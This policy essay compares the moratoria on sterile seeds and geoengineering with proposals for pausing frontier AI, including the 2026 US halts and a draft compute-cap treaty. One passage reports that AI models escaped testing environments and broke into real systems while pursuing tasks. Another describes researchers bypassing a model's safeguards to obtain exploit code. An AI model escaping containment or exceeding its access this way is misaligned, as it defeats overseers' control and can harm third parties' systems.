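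Other researchers have met the same two obstacles. According to *A Prospective Review on Selectable Marker-Free Genome Engineered Rice*, getting recombinases to cut out every copy of their target is still difficult. In *Design and evolution of the tetracycline repressor into sulfonylurea herbicide-responsive gene switches*, researchers altered the repressor protein so that a common type of herbicide releases it, which could replace tetracycline. Some of their plants grew stunted after treatment. A practical trigger was one of the parts missing in 1998, and scientists are still improving it.

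Technical difficulty is only part of an answer, though, since a company that expected large profits might have spent enough to overcome it. Delta and Pine Land had cheaper ways to stop farmers replanting. US patent law forbids farmers to replant seed with patented traits, and 37 of the 44 cotton varieties the company sold in 2006 carried such traits. Buyers also had to sign a licence. In 2013 the US Supreme Court confirmed, in Monsanto's case against an Indiana soybean farmer, that growing a new crop from patented seed without permission infringes the patent. Cotton seed also comes out of the gin covered in short fibres that must be removed before modern planters can sow it, so most American cotton farmers bought new seed anyway.

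These substitutes had gaps. In 2000 the company's varieties grew on about 80 percent of the cotton land in the high plains of Texas and Oklahoma, but it had sold only part of that seed because farmers there saved much of their own. The gap was wider abroad. The company told investors that sterility could open "significant worldwide seed markets" in crops that farmers replant. Most of the extra profit therefore lay in countries that belonged to the Convention, including Brazil and India, which later legislated against the technology. If the moratorium and the national laws affected the company, they probably did so by making those markets look closed. But the company had another option even there, cotton hybrids, which it was developing mainly for China and India.

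Firms have also avoided related technologies that no moratorium covers. George and colleagues found that very few engineered organisms have reached the market with built-in genetic containment, and their examples include microbes with "kill switches". They point to added cost, regulatory uncertainty and fear of controversy, and suggest that the fight over sterile seed may have taught companies to fear controversy. Two reviews of containment methods, *Transgene Biocontainment Strategies for Molecular Farming* and *Transgene Bioconfinement*, say sterile seed was not commercialised partly because of public opposition. The first adds that the system costs more, needs an added chemical and makes a crop harder to propagate.

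Oliver and colleagues applied for the patent on 7 June 1995, and under the rules for that filing date it expired by June 2015 at the latest. Other companies have since been free to use the original design without paying for it, but none is known to have done so. Monsanto's pledge and its ownership of the patent therefore cannot fully explain the restraint of the past eleven years.

We can be fairly confident that the moratorium made little difference before 2007, when Monsanto bought Delta and Pine Land. Until then, a determined developer was free to test the seed in its own country but never got that far. We can be less confident about the later years, because any firm that considered developing the seed would have faced the moratorium, the national laws and the memory of the campaign all at once, and firms rarely publish their reasons for not starting something.

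### What cooling would cost, and who would gain

The case for calling geoengineering a temptation rests on AI Impacts' comparison of direct costs of $1 billion to $10 billion a year with benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion. AI Impacts also allowed for indirect losses, such as lower output from solar panels, of up to about $100 billion a year.

Engineers' estimates suggest that a few billion dollars a year would not pay for a programme that cancels most of the warming. Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Tactics and Costs in the First 15 Years*, calculated an average of about $2.25 billion a year for a programme that starts small. At their price of about $1,500 a ton, that pays for roughly 1.5 million tons of material a year, enough for perhaps 0.15°C of cooling. Wake Smith's *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* (2020) gives about $18 billion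 a year for each degree avoided. Horton and Irvine, in SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI*, likewise put one degree of cooling at tens of billions of dollars a year, after at least two decades of preparation.

The newest cost estimates are lower but leave more out. SRM360's *Planes for SAI May Be Closer and Cheaper Than Previously Thought* reports that the aerospace company Iris Aero has designed an uncrewed aircraft that could carry 7.5 tons to about 18 kilometres. Two prototypes would cost about 120 million dollars and take three years. Bringing the design to mass production would take another billion dollars and three more years. A fleet of 267 aircraft, at 20 million dollars each, could then lift a million tons a year for about 930 million dollars in flying costs.

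That would cool the planet by roughly a tenth of a degree, so the flights alone would cost more than 9 billion a year for a full degree of cooling. Air bases, insurance and the particles would be extra.

At Smith's price, cancelling 1.5°C of warming would cost governments 27 billion dollars a year, nearly three times the top of AI Impacts' range. Adding 100 billion of indirect losses brings the total to 127 billion. The lowest estimate of the benefit is almost eight times that, so the conclusion that cooling is cheap for the world still holds.

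The benefit is less certain than the cost. The Royal Society's 2025 report, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Royal Society Report Geoengineering Is a Really Bad Idea* (2025), found robust evidence that a globally coordinated programme could lower temperatures, but significant uncertainty about how much cooling a given amount of spraying would produce. The cooling would also last only as long as the spraying. According to Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, written by a former supporter of research on the subject, if governments stopped suddenly, most of the warming that spraying had masked would return within one to five years.

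A rough calculation shows how much depends on that risk. If geoengineering brings benefits of 1 trillion dollars a year and costs 127 billion, the annual surplus is about 870 billion. A one percent annual chance of a disaster costing 87 trillion, most of a year's world output, would cancel that surplus. If the benefits are 10 trillion, a disaster with the same probability would have to cost several times world output to do the same. People who disagree about geoengineering often agree on the price of the aircraft but not on the risk of disaster.

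A government acting alone might lose money. AI Impacts put the net gain for one large country at around 10 billion dollars a year, but at Smith's price that country would pay 18 billion for one degree of cooling. AI Impacts based its figure on what countries now spend on climate policy, which may understate what a badly hit country would pay. Still, because the benefit is spread over the whole world, no single government has a strong reason to buy. Stardust's investors are betting that some government will become a customer, but none is known to have signed a contract.

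### Why nobody has cooled the planet

No government could have begun large-scale spraying over the tropics by now, because nobody has built the aircraft. A large state could easily afford the billion dollars needed to develop them, so the restraint has been in not developing them. The 2010 text never covered that stage, since designing a plane does not affect biodiversity. The United States, which the Convention does not bind, has refrained from developing the aircraft just as the Convention's members have.

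AI Impacts attributes the restraint first to a taboo on publishing, and then to opposition from scientists and campaigners. Researchers produced one or two papers a year on geoengineering until 2006, when the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen broke the taboo with an essay. By 2009 they were producing more than fifty a year. Opposition then kept funding scarce and blocked outdoor experiments. According to AI Impacts, large countries will not deploy a technology that nobody has tested outdoors.

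The last step is the weakest. O'Loughlin and Visioni, in *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, defend small experiments but concede that they cannot settle most large-scale questions, such as what would happen to the monsoons. Even with the results of every such experiment, a government would still be uncertain about rainfall. The other steps fit the record better, and none depends on the moratorium. The Nation's *Scientists* described the United States as having no official research programme and only limited funding at a time when no international rule applied to the country.

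The parties to the Convention strengthened their wording on the moratorium in Cali in late 2024, yet funding for research on reflecting sunlight rose almost threefold in 2025, according to Geoengineering Monitor. The lack of permission from the Convention was apparently not what had held funders back.

Scientists who oppose outdoor trials also give their own reasons. In a 2025 letter quoted by O'Loughlin and Visioni, the climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann objected to Britain's programme. They doubted that field trials could answer the important questions and feared that the trials would develop a tool for a reckless leader to use. Local people had other reasons, mostly about consent and secrecy. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) states that community opposition has stopped many experiments, and the disputes over SCoPEx and the Alameda sprayer fit that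 description.

Fear of blame probably matters too, though the evidence is indirect and no official is known to have given it as the reason for holding back. In July 2025, floods in central Texas killed more than 130 people, and many Americans blamed the cloud-seeding company Rainmaker, which had worked in the area two days earlier. Meteorologists said seeding could not have caused rain on that scale. A government that sprayed the upper atmosphere would invite similar accusations after droughts and floods anywhere in the world.

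The moratorium is almost certainly not the main reason that nobody has used geoengineering to cool the planet. Its effect on small experiments is harder to judge, because campaigners cited it in several disputes that other objections might have decided anyway. Nobody knows how much it would restrain a government that had the aircraft ready.

### What the texts added

Officials are known to have used a Convention decision against a particular geoengineering project only twice. Germany's environment ministry relied on the 2008 decision when it tried to stop LOHAFEX, but it lost the argument. Mexico's environment ministry cited the 2010 decision after the Make Sunsets flights, but it also gave two other reasons. No funder is known to have turned down a project because of either moratorium, and no regulator is known to have refused an application for sterile seed for that reason.

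Officials could still use the texts as a default. A ministry could point to a decision by about 190 governments instead of building its own case for refusing, and the applicant would then have to explain why the decision should not apply. In the LOHAFEX dispute, this put the burden of proof on the scientists, who had to wait at sea for new reviews.

The geoengineering moratorium gave protesters a shared demand. Some of the groups that opposed SPICE in 2011 objected to patents, others objected to any manipulation of nature, and others feared for poor countries, but all of them could ask the British government to honour the same paragraph of the moratorium.

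Delay may have mattered more than the moratorium or the patent dispute. If the SPICE balloon had flown on schedule, the patent dispute that helped end the project could not have stopped the flight. The moratorium was one of several grounds for the protest that preceded the delay, so it may have contributed to the outcome without anyone basing the decision on it.

The texts' largest effect was probably to spare governments some decisions. Without paragraph 23, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could each have announced a permissive policy on sterile seed and waited for applicants, without first having to persuade everyone else. Given the state of the technology, it is doubtful that any would have applied.

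### Did the 2010 text chill research?

Some critics argue instead that the geoengineering moratorium did have an effect, and a harmful one. In their view, it discouraged careful, publicly funded scientists, who worry about their reputations and next grants, but did not stop people without those concerns. Make Sunsets launched its first balloons without asking anyone, whereas Harvard's researchers released nothing after years of consultation.

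If the charge were right, the loss to science would be real. O'Loughlin and Visioni point out that nearly all research on stratospheric particles relies on computer models, and that the models disagree about rainfall and ozone. One reason is that droplets form and clump together on scales far too small for a global model to represent, so each modelling team uses its own approximation. Volcanoes provide some data, but their plumes are far larger than those an aircraft would leave. Releasing a small amount of material and measuring it could narrow the differences between models.

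Defenders of the moratorium can reply that it exempts small studies, and that no government is known to have used it to refuse one. The growth in papers began before 2010 and funding has risen sharply since 2024, which is not what we would expect if the moratorium had deterred research. A ban on deployment can also coexist with research. Beer reported in *Solar Geoengineering Means ‘Game Over’ for Life on Earth, Critics Warn* that the Climate Overshoot Commission, a panel of former diplomats, policy experts and scientists, called in 2023 for a global moratorium that left room for research. Critics objected, as the headline shows. Some opponents would not mind if research were deterred. The Breakthrough Journal essay questions whether even the research is wise, because no institution has the legitimacy to decide when to start cooling or how to stop.

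The critics are also only partly right about rogue actors. Horton and Irvine estimate that a rich individual could modify a business jet and release a few tons of sulphur dioxide for about 30 million dollars, but this would have no effect on the climate. Smith considers a programme large enough to change the temperature to be beyond individuals and small states. Smith and Wagner expect such a programme to need about 4,000 flights in the first year and 4,000 more in each year after that, which nobody could keep secret. The rogue actors whom the moratorium fails to restrain could therefore embarrass the field but not cool the planet. Some governments, including the United States, could cool it, and they are a separate problem.

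The charge is most convincing for ocean iron experiments. Scientists have run none since LOHAFEX, though at their earlier pace they would have run about a dozen more by now. The 2008 exemption covered only coastal waters, which gave cautious funders a clear reason to refuse experiments farther out. But LOHAFEX had also given disappointing results, research ships are expensive, and the London Protocol's members added their own review procedure in 2010. American scientists, who had led several of the early experiments, stopped as well, although the Convention did not apply to them. The moratorium may well have contributed to the halt, but there is no good way to separate its effect from those of the other causes.

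## How far does frontier AI resemble sterile seeds and geoengineering?

Complying with either moratorium never cost anyone much money, because sterile seed had cheap substitutes and geoengineering had no buyers. Frontier AI already has customers, shareholders and armed forces that want more of it. The table compares the three technologies on the points that matter most for restraint. Geoengineering there means only sunlight reflection.

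| | Sterile seeds | Geoengineering | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | Seed companies | The whole world, unevenly | Developers, chipmakers, users, governments |
| Money at stake | No sales | No sales; possible benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year | One developer worth about $2 trillion; one chipmaker with revenue of $115.8 billion a quarter |
| Capable actors | A few seed companies | A few large states | Three leading US companies, with Chinese ones months behind |
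| Military value | None | Slight | High |
| Ease of detection | Easy once on sale | Easy at full scale, hard for small tests | Large data centres are easy to find, but their work is hard to identify |
| Where harm would start | Fields and seed markets | Deployment | Possibly in the laboratory, before release |
| Spread of know-how | Public patent, unused | Published research, but no suitable aircraft | Downloadable models three to seven months behind the best |
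| Speed of change | "Several years" from sale in both 2000 and 2006 | At least two decades of preparation for 1°C of cooling | Length of tasks doubles about every 3.6 months |
| Current users | None | None | More than a billion people |

### Who gains, and how much

Monsanto paid about $1.5 billion for Delta and Pine Land in 2007. The price covered the whole company, including its cotton varieties, so the sterile-seed patent was presumably worth far less. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares when it went public on 19 November 2026 and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By 4 December the shares stood about 45 percent above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). That implies a value of about $2.2 trillion, more than a thousand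 times what Monsanto paid.

Share prices reflect investors' hopes, and Anthropic's fell below the offer price within its first week. Chip sales are firmer evidence. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made a net income of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in one quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Stardust once told investors that its cooling system might bring in about $1.5 billion a year, which is a little more than Nvidia's average daily revenue in that quarter.

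Geoengineering might be worth more to the world than frontier AI companies are, if AI Impacts is right about the benefits. But nobody can charge for it, because a country that refuses to pay is cooled anyway. AI developers charge by subscription or by usage. A government that holds back geoengineering therefore takes income from almost nobody, while one that halted frontier AI would face companies and investors who could calculate their losses.

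Most pause proposals would stop developers from building stronger models but let people keep the ones they already use, so the number of users is a weaker argument against a pause than it first appears. Investors would lose more than users, because investors have paid for models that do not exist yet.

### Who could build it, and who could copy it

Frontier AI resembles the older cases in that only a few companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest public models, but followers catch up much faster. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best downloadable model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on 3 December. For hacking skills, the research group Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). If only the leading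 American companies stopped and everyone else kept up their pace, downloadable models would match theirs within three to seven months.

If the leading developers paused, the others might not keep up their pace. Some of them use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters reported that, according to one US official, Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The followers would slow down soon after the leaders stopped if distillation is the main reason, but would overtake the leaders if it is only one factor among several.

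The patent on sterile seed has expired, yet no company is known to have used the design, so the spread of know-how does not defeat a moratorium unless someone also wants the product. Many people want free AI models, and a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

### Military value

Sterile seed has no military use. The United States seeded clouds over South-East Asia during the Vietnam War to make supply routes impassable, and a 1977 treaty forbids using changes to the environment as a weapon. But cooling the whole planet would be a poor way to attack anyone, because the attacker would share the effects.

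Officials talk about frontier AI very differently from sterile seeds and geoengineering. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons in June 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the investor David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of technology advisers, calling Anthropic's Mythos model a "cyber weapon". Anthropic had warned that Mythos was good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. When governments let the seed and geoengineering texts pass, none of them had to worry that a rival would use either technology against it.

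### Where the harm would start

The parties to the Convention could safely leave work in greenhouses and laboratories out of both moratoria, because a sterile plant in a greenhouse cannot make farmers dependent on a seed company and a computer model of the atmosphere cannot change rainfall.

AI can cause harm before its developer releases it. In the summer of 2026, developers and others found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies had escaped internal testing environments, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Some had broken into real computer systems while trying to complete a task. Recursive self-improvement, which many pause campaigners fear most, would take place almost entirely inside a company, so an exemption for small studies in a "controlled setting", copied from the 2010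 text, could cover it.

This stage is also hard to observe from outside. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

### How fast it changes

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (20 November 2026), METR put it at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks and estimated that it doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software, so the measure is a rough guide to other work.

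At the rate METR estimated, the length of the tasks AI models can complete would double six or seven times in the two years between ordinary meetings of the Convention's parties, roughly a hundredfold increase. If models could do 27-hour tasks at the first meeting, they could do tasks of about 2,700 hours by the second, which is more than a person works in a year. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. Sterile seed technology, by contrast, was barely advancing from 2003 to 2006, so delegates did little harm by repeatedly postponing the expert report on it.

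The supply of AI hardware is growing more slowly, but still fast. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are no such figures for sterile seeds or geoengineering, because neither technology went into production.

Domestic lawmakers are not much quicker than diplomats. *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, notes that California took almost three years after ChatGPT's launch to pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law. It criticises Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for wanting transparency first and binding rules later while expecting powerful AI within a year or two.

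### Where the analogy holds

Governments agreed to the moratoria on sterile seeds and geoengineering before anyone had seen the harm they feared. Both are counterexamples to a common objection to an AI pause, which is that nuclear arms treaties came after Hiroshima, while a pause on superintelligence would have to come before anyone had seen the danger. But governments gave up little by agreeing to these moratoria, so the objection still has force where restraint means giving up a lot.

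The burden-of-proof argument also appears in the debate over frontier AI. Amodei argues in an essay that the risks are now clearly present and that governments should regulate frontier models like aircraft, with mandatory technical testing. A developer would have to show that its model was safe, much as paragraph 23 leaves it to supporters of sterile seed to supply the missing data. But aviation regulators approve aircraft one design at a time, which is closer to the "case by case" assessment that Australia wanted for sterile seed in Granada than to the seed moratorium, which covers the whole class.

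The public is uneasy in all three cases. An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast, and CyberScoop describes a broad voter backlash against AI and data centres in the midterm elections the following month. In 2023, YouGov found around 60 percent support for a six-month pause. This support is broader than either older campaign had, but perhaps less committed. The farmers who demonstrated in Curitiba feared for their livelihoods, while many people who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast also use it every day.

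Campaigning has also been easier in all three cases because only a few companies are involved. Campaigners could name Monsanto, and they can now name Anthropic and OpenAI. Monsanto gave up sterile seed at little cost and kept its other products, but an AI company that gave up frontier models would lose its main business.

### The halts of 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 went only to selected defenders of computer networks. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg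 Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

A report by Amazon researchers prompted the US government's directive to suspend access to Fable 5. The researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the finding was too minor to justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would halt nearly every new model in the industry.

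Anthropic then ran the test on other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official said the company's response to the government's concerns had caused the order. Anthropic says it received only spoken evidence, so outsiders cannot easily judge between the two accounts.

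The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, although it also blocked more harmless requests. Sobhan reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out Anthropic's promises in a letter: to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

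OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. On 26 June, at the government's request, it limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers approved by the administration. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a Commerce Department centre tested the model. OpenAI released it to everyone on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). OpenAI told O'Brien that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default".

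In practice the government kept control of releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described officials choosing which companies could use new models. An executive order in June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to let the government test models for up to 30 days before release. The White House finished the detailed framework in August but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers.

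The June order is strong evidence that a government can stop a profitable AI product. It took effect within hours, under existing law, against one of the most valuable companies in the industry. By comparison, Mexico took nine months to respond to the Make Sunsets launches.

The order is much weaker evidence that governments could agree on a pause. It applied to Anthropic because the company is American, and it was directed at foreigners. Americans could have kept their access if Anthropic had been able to tell its users apart. The order was a way of keeping an advantage from rivals, whereas under a moratorium every party gives the advantage up. Some European lawmakers responded by calling the order a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to have its own AI. A halt imposed by one country can therefore increase the number of capable actors.

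Neither halt stopped anyone from training a model, and both ended within three weeks. The moratoria's main defect was that the Convention's parties set conditions for going ahead without saying who would judge whether they had been met. The halts had the opposite problem, since in June everyone knew who would decide, but the Commerce Department had published no test for Anthropic to pass.

Companies can also hold back on their own. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its latest model by six weeks, less than half of METR's doubling time, to strengthen its safeguards, and would limit its employees' use of the model in the meantime. He said Anthropic would not stand still while competitors passed it.

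### Could governments hold it back?

People who think an international pause is feasible cite the two moratoria and the cases that Maas collected. Some also cite Germany, which closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023. Public opposition had surged after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, and the government shut down working plants that supplied a large share of Germany's electricity. Even the lowest estimates put the cost at about 18 billion euros. Germany is therefore a counterexample to the claim that rich countries never abandon a profitable technology. But it could buy electricity from its neighbours, and no rival became more dangerous to it by keeping reactors.

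Their other main argument is that AI depends on very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print their finest patterns. Epoch AI's figures strengthen the argument. When the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year, the past twelve months account for at least three fifths of all the AI computing power ever sold, so a country cut off from new chips would soon have only a small share of the total.

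Muhammad Amir, a researcher in security studies, disputes this in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. He notes that within a year of Washington restricting China's access to advanced chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. This is weaker evidence than Amir suggests, because TSMC had been selling chips of that generation since 2018, and a phone needs one chip while a data centre needs tens of thousands. Kimi's three-month lag is better evidence that chip controls, though they may have slowed Chinese developers, have not kept them far behind.

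Critics also warn that a pause could make AI more dangerous when it ends. If developers stopped training but factories kept improving and selling chips, the computing power sold each year would be about six times higher after two years. Developers could then make progress in one jump that they would otherwise have made in steps, with less chance to find and fix problems along the way. A pause could also cover chips, or end in stages, but either change would make a pause harder to agree on.

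Rivalry is the objection that even supporters of a pause take most seriously. Amir argues that Washington would not accept a freeze unless it could confirm that Beijing was complying, and that Beijing would not stop while American companies were ahead. According to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), Amodei said on 6 December that the United States should pause only as part of a verifiable global deal that included China. He put the chances of such a deal at "very low", especially of it lasting, but thought governments should try. In China, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares only days before its June call for a slowdown. A Chinese official could easily read that call as a leading company's attempt to protect its lead,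 though the timing does not prove it was insincere.

The two governments have agreed on smaller things. Worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). At the summit, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). In November they agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions, but neither side had explained how this would work at the time of Udinmwen's report (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

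Amir recommends these two measures in place of a pause. Each government benefits from them whatever the other does, because weapons that might escalate without permission endanger the country that owns them. The weakness of this approach is that it selects the agreements that require the least sacrifice. The two moratoria also required little sacrifice from the parties, which is a large part of why they lasted.

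Amodei's alternative is a slowdown. Democracies would regulate their developers, while chip controls, better security and action against distillation would hold China back enough for them to slow down without being overtaken. He also expects the Chinese government to restrain its companies somewhat, because AI threatens its political control. This plan doesn't require trust, but it could destroy what trust there is, because Chinese negotiators are unlikely to see export controls designed to keep their country behind as a step towards shared restraint.

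**The lack of an agreed measure** is another problem. In Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, asks what exactly the United States and China would have to achieve before they could resume, who would decide whether they had, and what would happen if they disagreed. The June order gives these questions some weight. Anthropic concluded that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a flaw in a model's safeguards, and it began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Supporters can reply that both moratoria have survived without answering Ball's questions, but no government has yet wanted to declare either set of conditions met. With AI, somebody would want to do so almost at once.

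Supporters' better answer to the argument from money is that several leading companies now say publicly that they would accept limits if their rivals were bound too, which seed companies never did as a group. If the companies mean it, an agreement would solve a problem for them. But shareholders who invested for growth might be less willing to accept limits, and the companies' commitment would be tested once a pause began to cost them revenue.

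The most serious objection in principle is to the power an enforcer would need. Ball asks whether the United States would need capital controls to stop investors from funding chip factories and laboratories in countries outside the deal, and whether it would have to take away researchers' passports to keep them at home. Both measures are common in autocracies. Others fear that any body able to police AI everywhere could also rule everyone permanently.

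How justified that fear is depends largely on how much computing power a dangerous model needs. As long as training takes tens of thousands of chips, inspectors can monitor buildings and chip factories rather than people, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear sites without controlling where physicists live. If better methods let a small team train such a model on ordinary equipment, inspectors would have to monitor people, and Ball's questions would become much harder to answer.

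## What would an AI pause have to say to avoid the same weaknesses?

The Convention's parties could leave gaps in both moratoria because hardly anyone was pushing against them. An AI pause would face companies with lawyers and large budgets from the first day, so its drafters would have to settle much of what the parties left open, starting with exactly what has to stop.

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty whose main rule was a worldwide cap on the compute that anyone may use to train a model. They left the enforcement agency to later negotiations. Later proposals kept the cap and concentrated on enforcement. The most detailed, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), contains fifteen draft articles with commentary. All four writers work at the Machine Intelligence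 Research Institute, a US organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, and two of them also wrote the proposal for a Halt. They call their numbers best guesses and concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

### Fifteen articles and a register of chips

The draft sorts training runs by size, counted in operations, the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs:

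- Above 10^24 operations, nobody may train a model. This is lower than it sounds, since 50 to 100 existing models had already passed that level by mid-2025.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the compute, and may use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing before training starts.
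- Below 10^22, anyone may train without asking.
- A model that existed before the agreement may receive further training of up to 10^23 operations.

Nobody can enforce limits on operations without knowing where the chips are, so the draft requires owners to keep any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, in a facility that inspectors can visit. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so an unregistered group of chips that small could reach the monitored level but would struggle to reach the banned one. Governments would have 120 days to find and register the larger groups, and would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any. Owners could keep running existing models, but would have to switch off their chips if inspectors could not tell what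 the chips were doing.

The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose models better or cheaper to train, let developers spread training over many small sites, or improve AI chips. Members would ban some of this research and monitor the rest. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

A technical body would run the system under an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. The Council would act by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

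Scher and colleagues also sketch how governments might get there in six stages, as an illustration and not a recommendation. In the first, the two countries would issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI, and start tracking chips. In the second, they would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other before large training runs. In the third, they would negotiate the limits and test the verification methods on each other. The full treaty would come in the fourth stage. The fifth would be a long period of work on safety, and the sixth would apply the results to building superintelligence safely.

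### Paragraph 8(w), rewritten for AI

If the parties had written the 2010 geoengineering paragraph about AI, with the draft's cap as the definition, it might have read:

> The parties invite governments to ensure that nobody trains an AI model with more than 10^24 operations, where this may endanger the public, until there is an adequate scientific basis for doing so and appropriate consideration of the risks. Small research studies are exempt if they need specific data, take place in a controlled setting and follow a thorough assessment.

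Suppose a country outside the agreement trains a model with 10^26 operations. The sentence is an invitation to all governments, so the country could decline it. Under the draft, members would already have refused to sell it AI chips, and they could then impose sanctions and eventually use force.

A company trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations and calls the work a safety study. Its data centre is locked and cut off from the internet, so the setting is controlled, and the run is small compared with the company's last one. The company has written its own assessment, and nobody has the authority to disagree. The draft has no general research exemption. The company could apply to the technical body for an exception, which may be granted for purposes such as safety evaluations, but the draft treats any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

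**Further training of an existing model.** A developer takes a model it finished before the agreement and trains it with another 5 × 10^23 operations. The sentence leaves unclear whether the earlier operations count, so the developer will say they don't. The draft forbids this run, but its limits apply to each run separately. A developer could therefore propose ten successive runs of 9 × 10^22 operations on the same model, and the inspectors would have to notice the pattern and refuse. A limit on the total training a model receives after the agreement would be safer.

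A run of 9.9 × 10^23 operations is just under the cap, so the sentence does not apply and the developer needs no assessment, though the draft's inspectors would still have to approve the run. When the agreement began, the resulting model would be well behind the frontier, but the same number of operations would produce a much better model a few years later.

### A fixed cap loosens by itself

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, because researchers find better training methods. If that continues, a fixed cap on training compute would allow 243 (3^5) times as much effective training after five years. A run capped at 10^24 operations would then be equivalent to a run of 2.43 × 10^26 operations when the cap was set.

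To hold ability constant, the parties would have to cut the cap to 10^24 / 243, or about 4 × 10^21 operations. That is below the threshold under which the draft lets anyone train without asking. Sixteen H100s could perform that many operations in three days, and a single one could in seven weeks.

The threefold figure may not hold under a pause. Progress could slow, because researchers found some of their improvements by running large experiments, which the cap would end. But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold by itself. Their proposal restricts research as well as compute because, as methods improve, a cap on compute alone would eventually force inspectors to monitor home computers.

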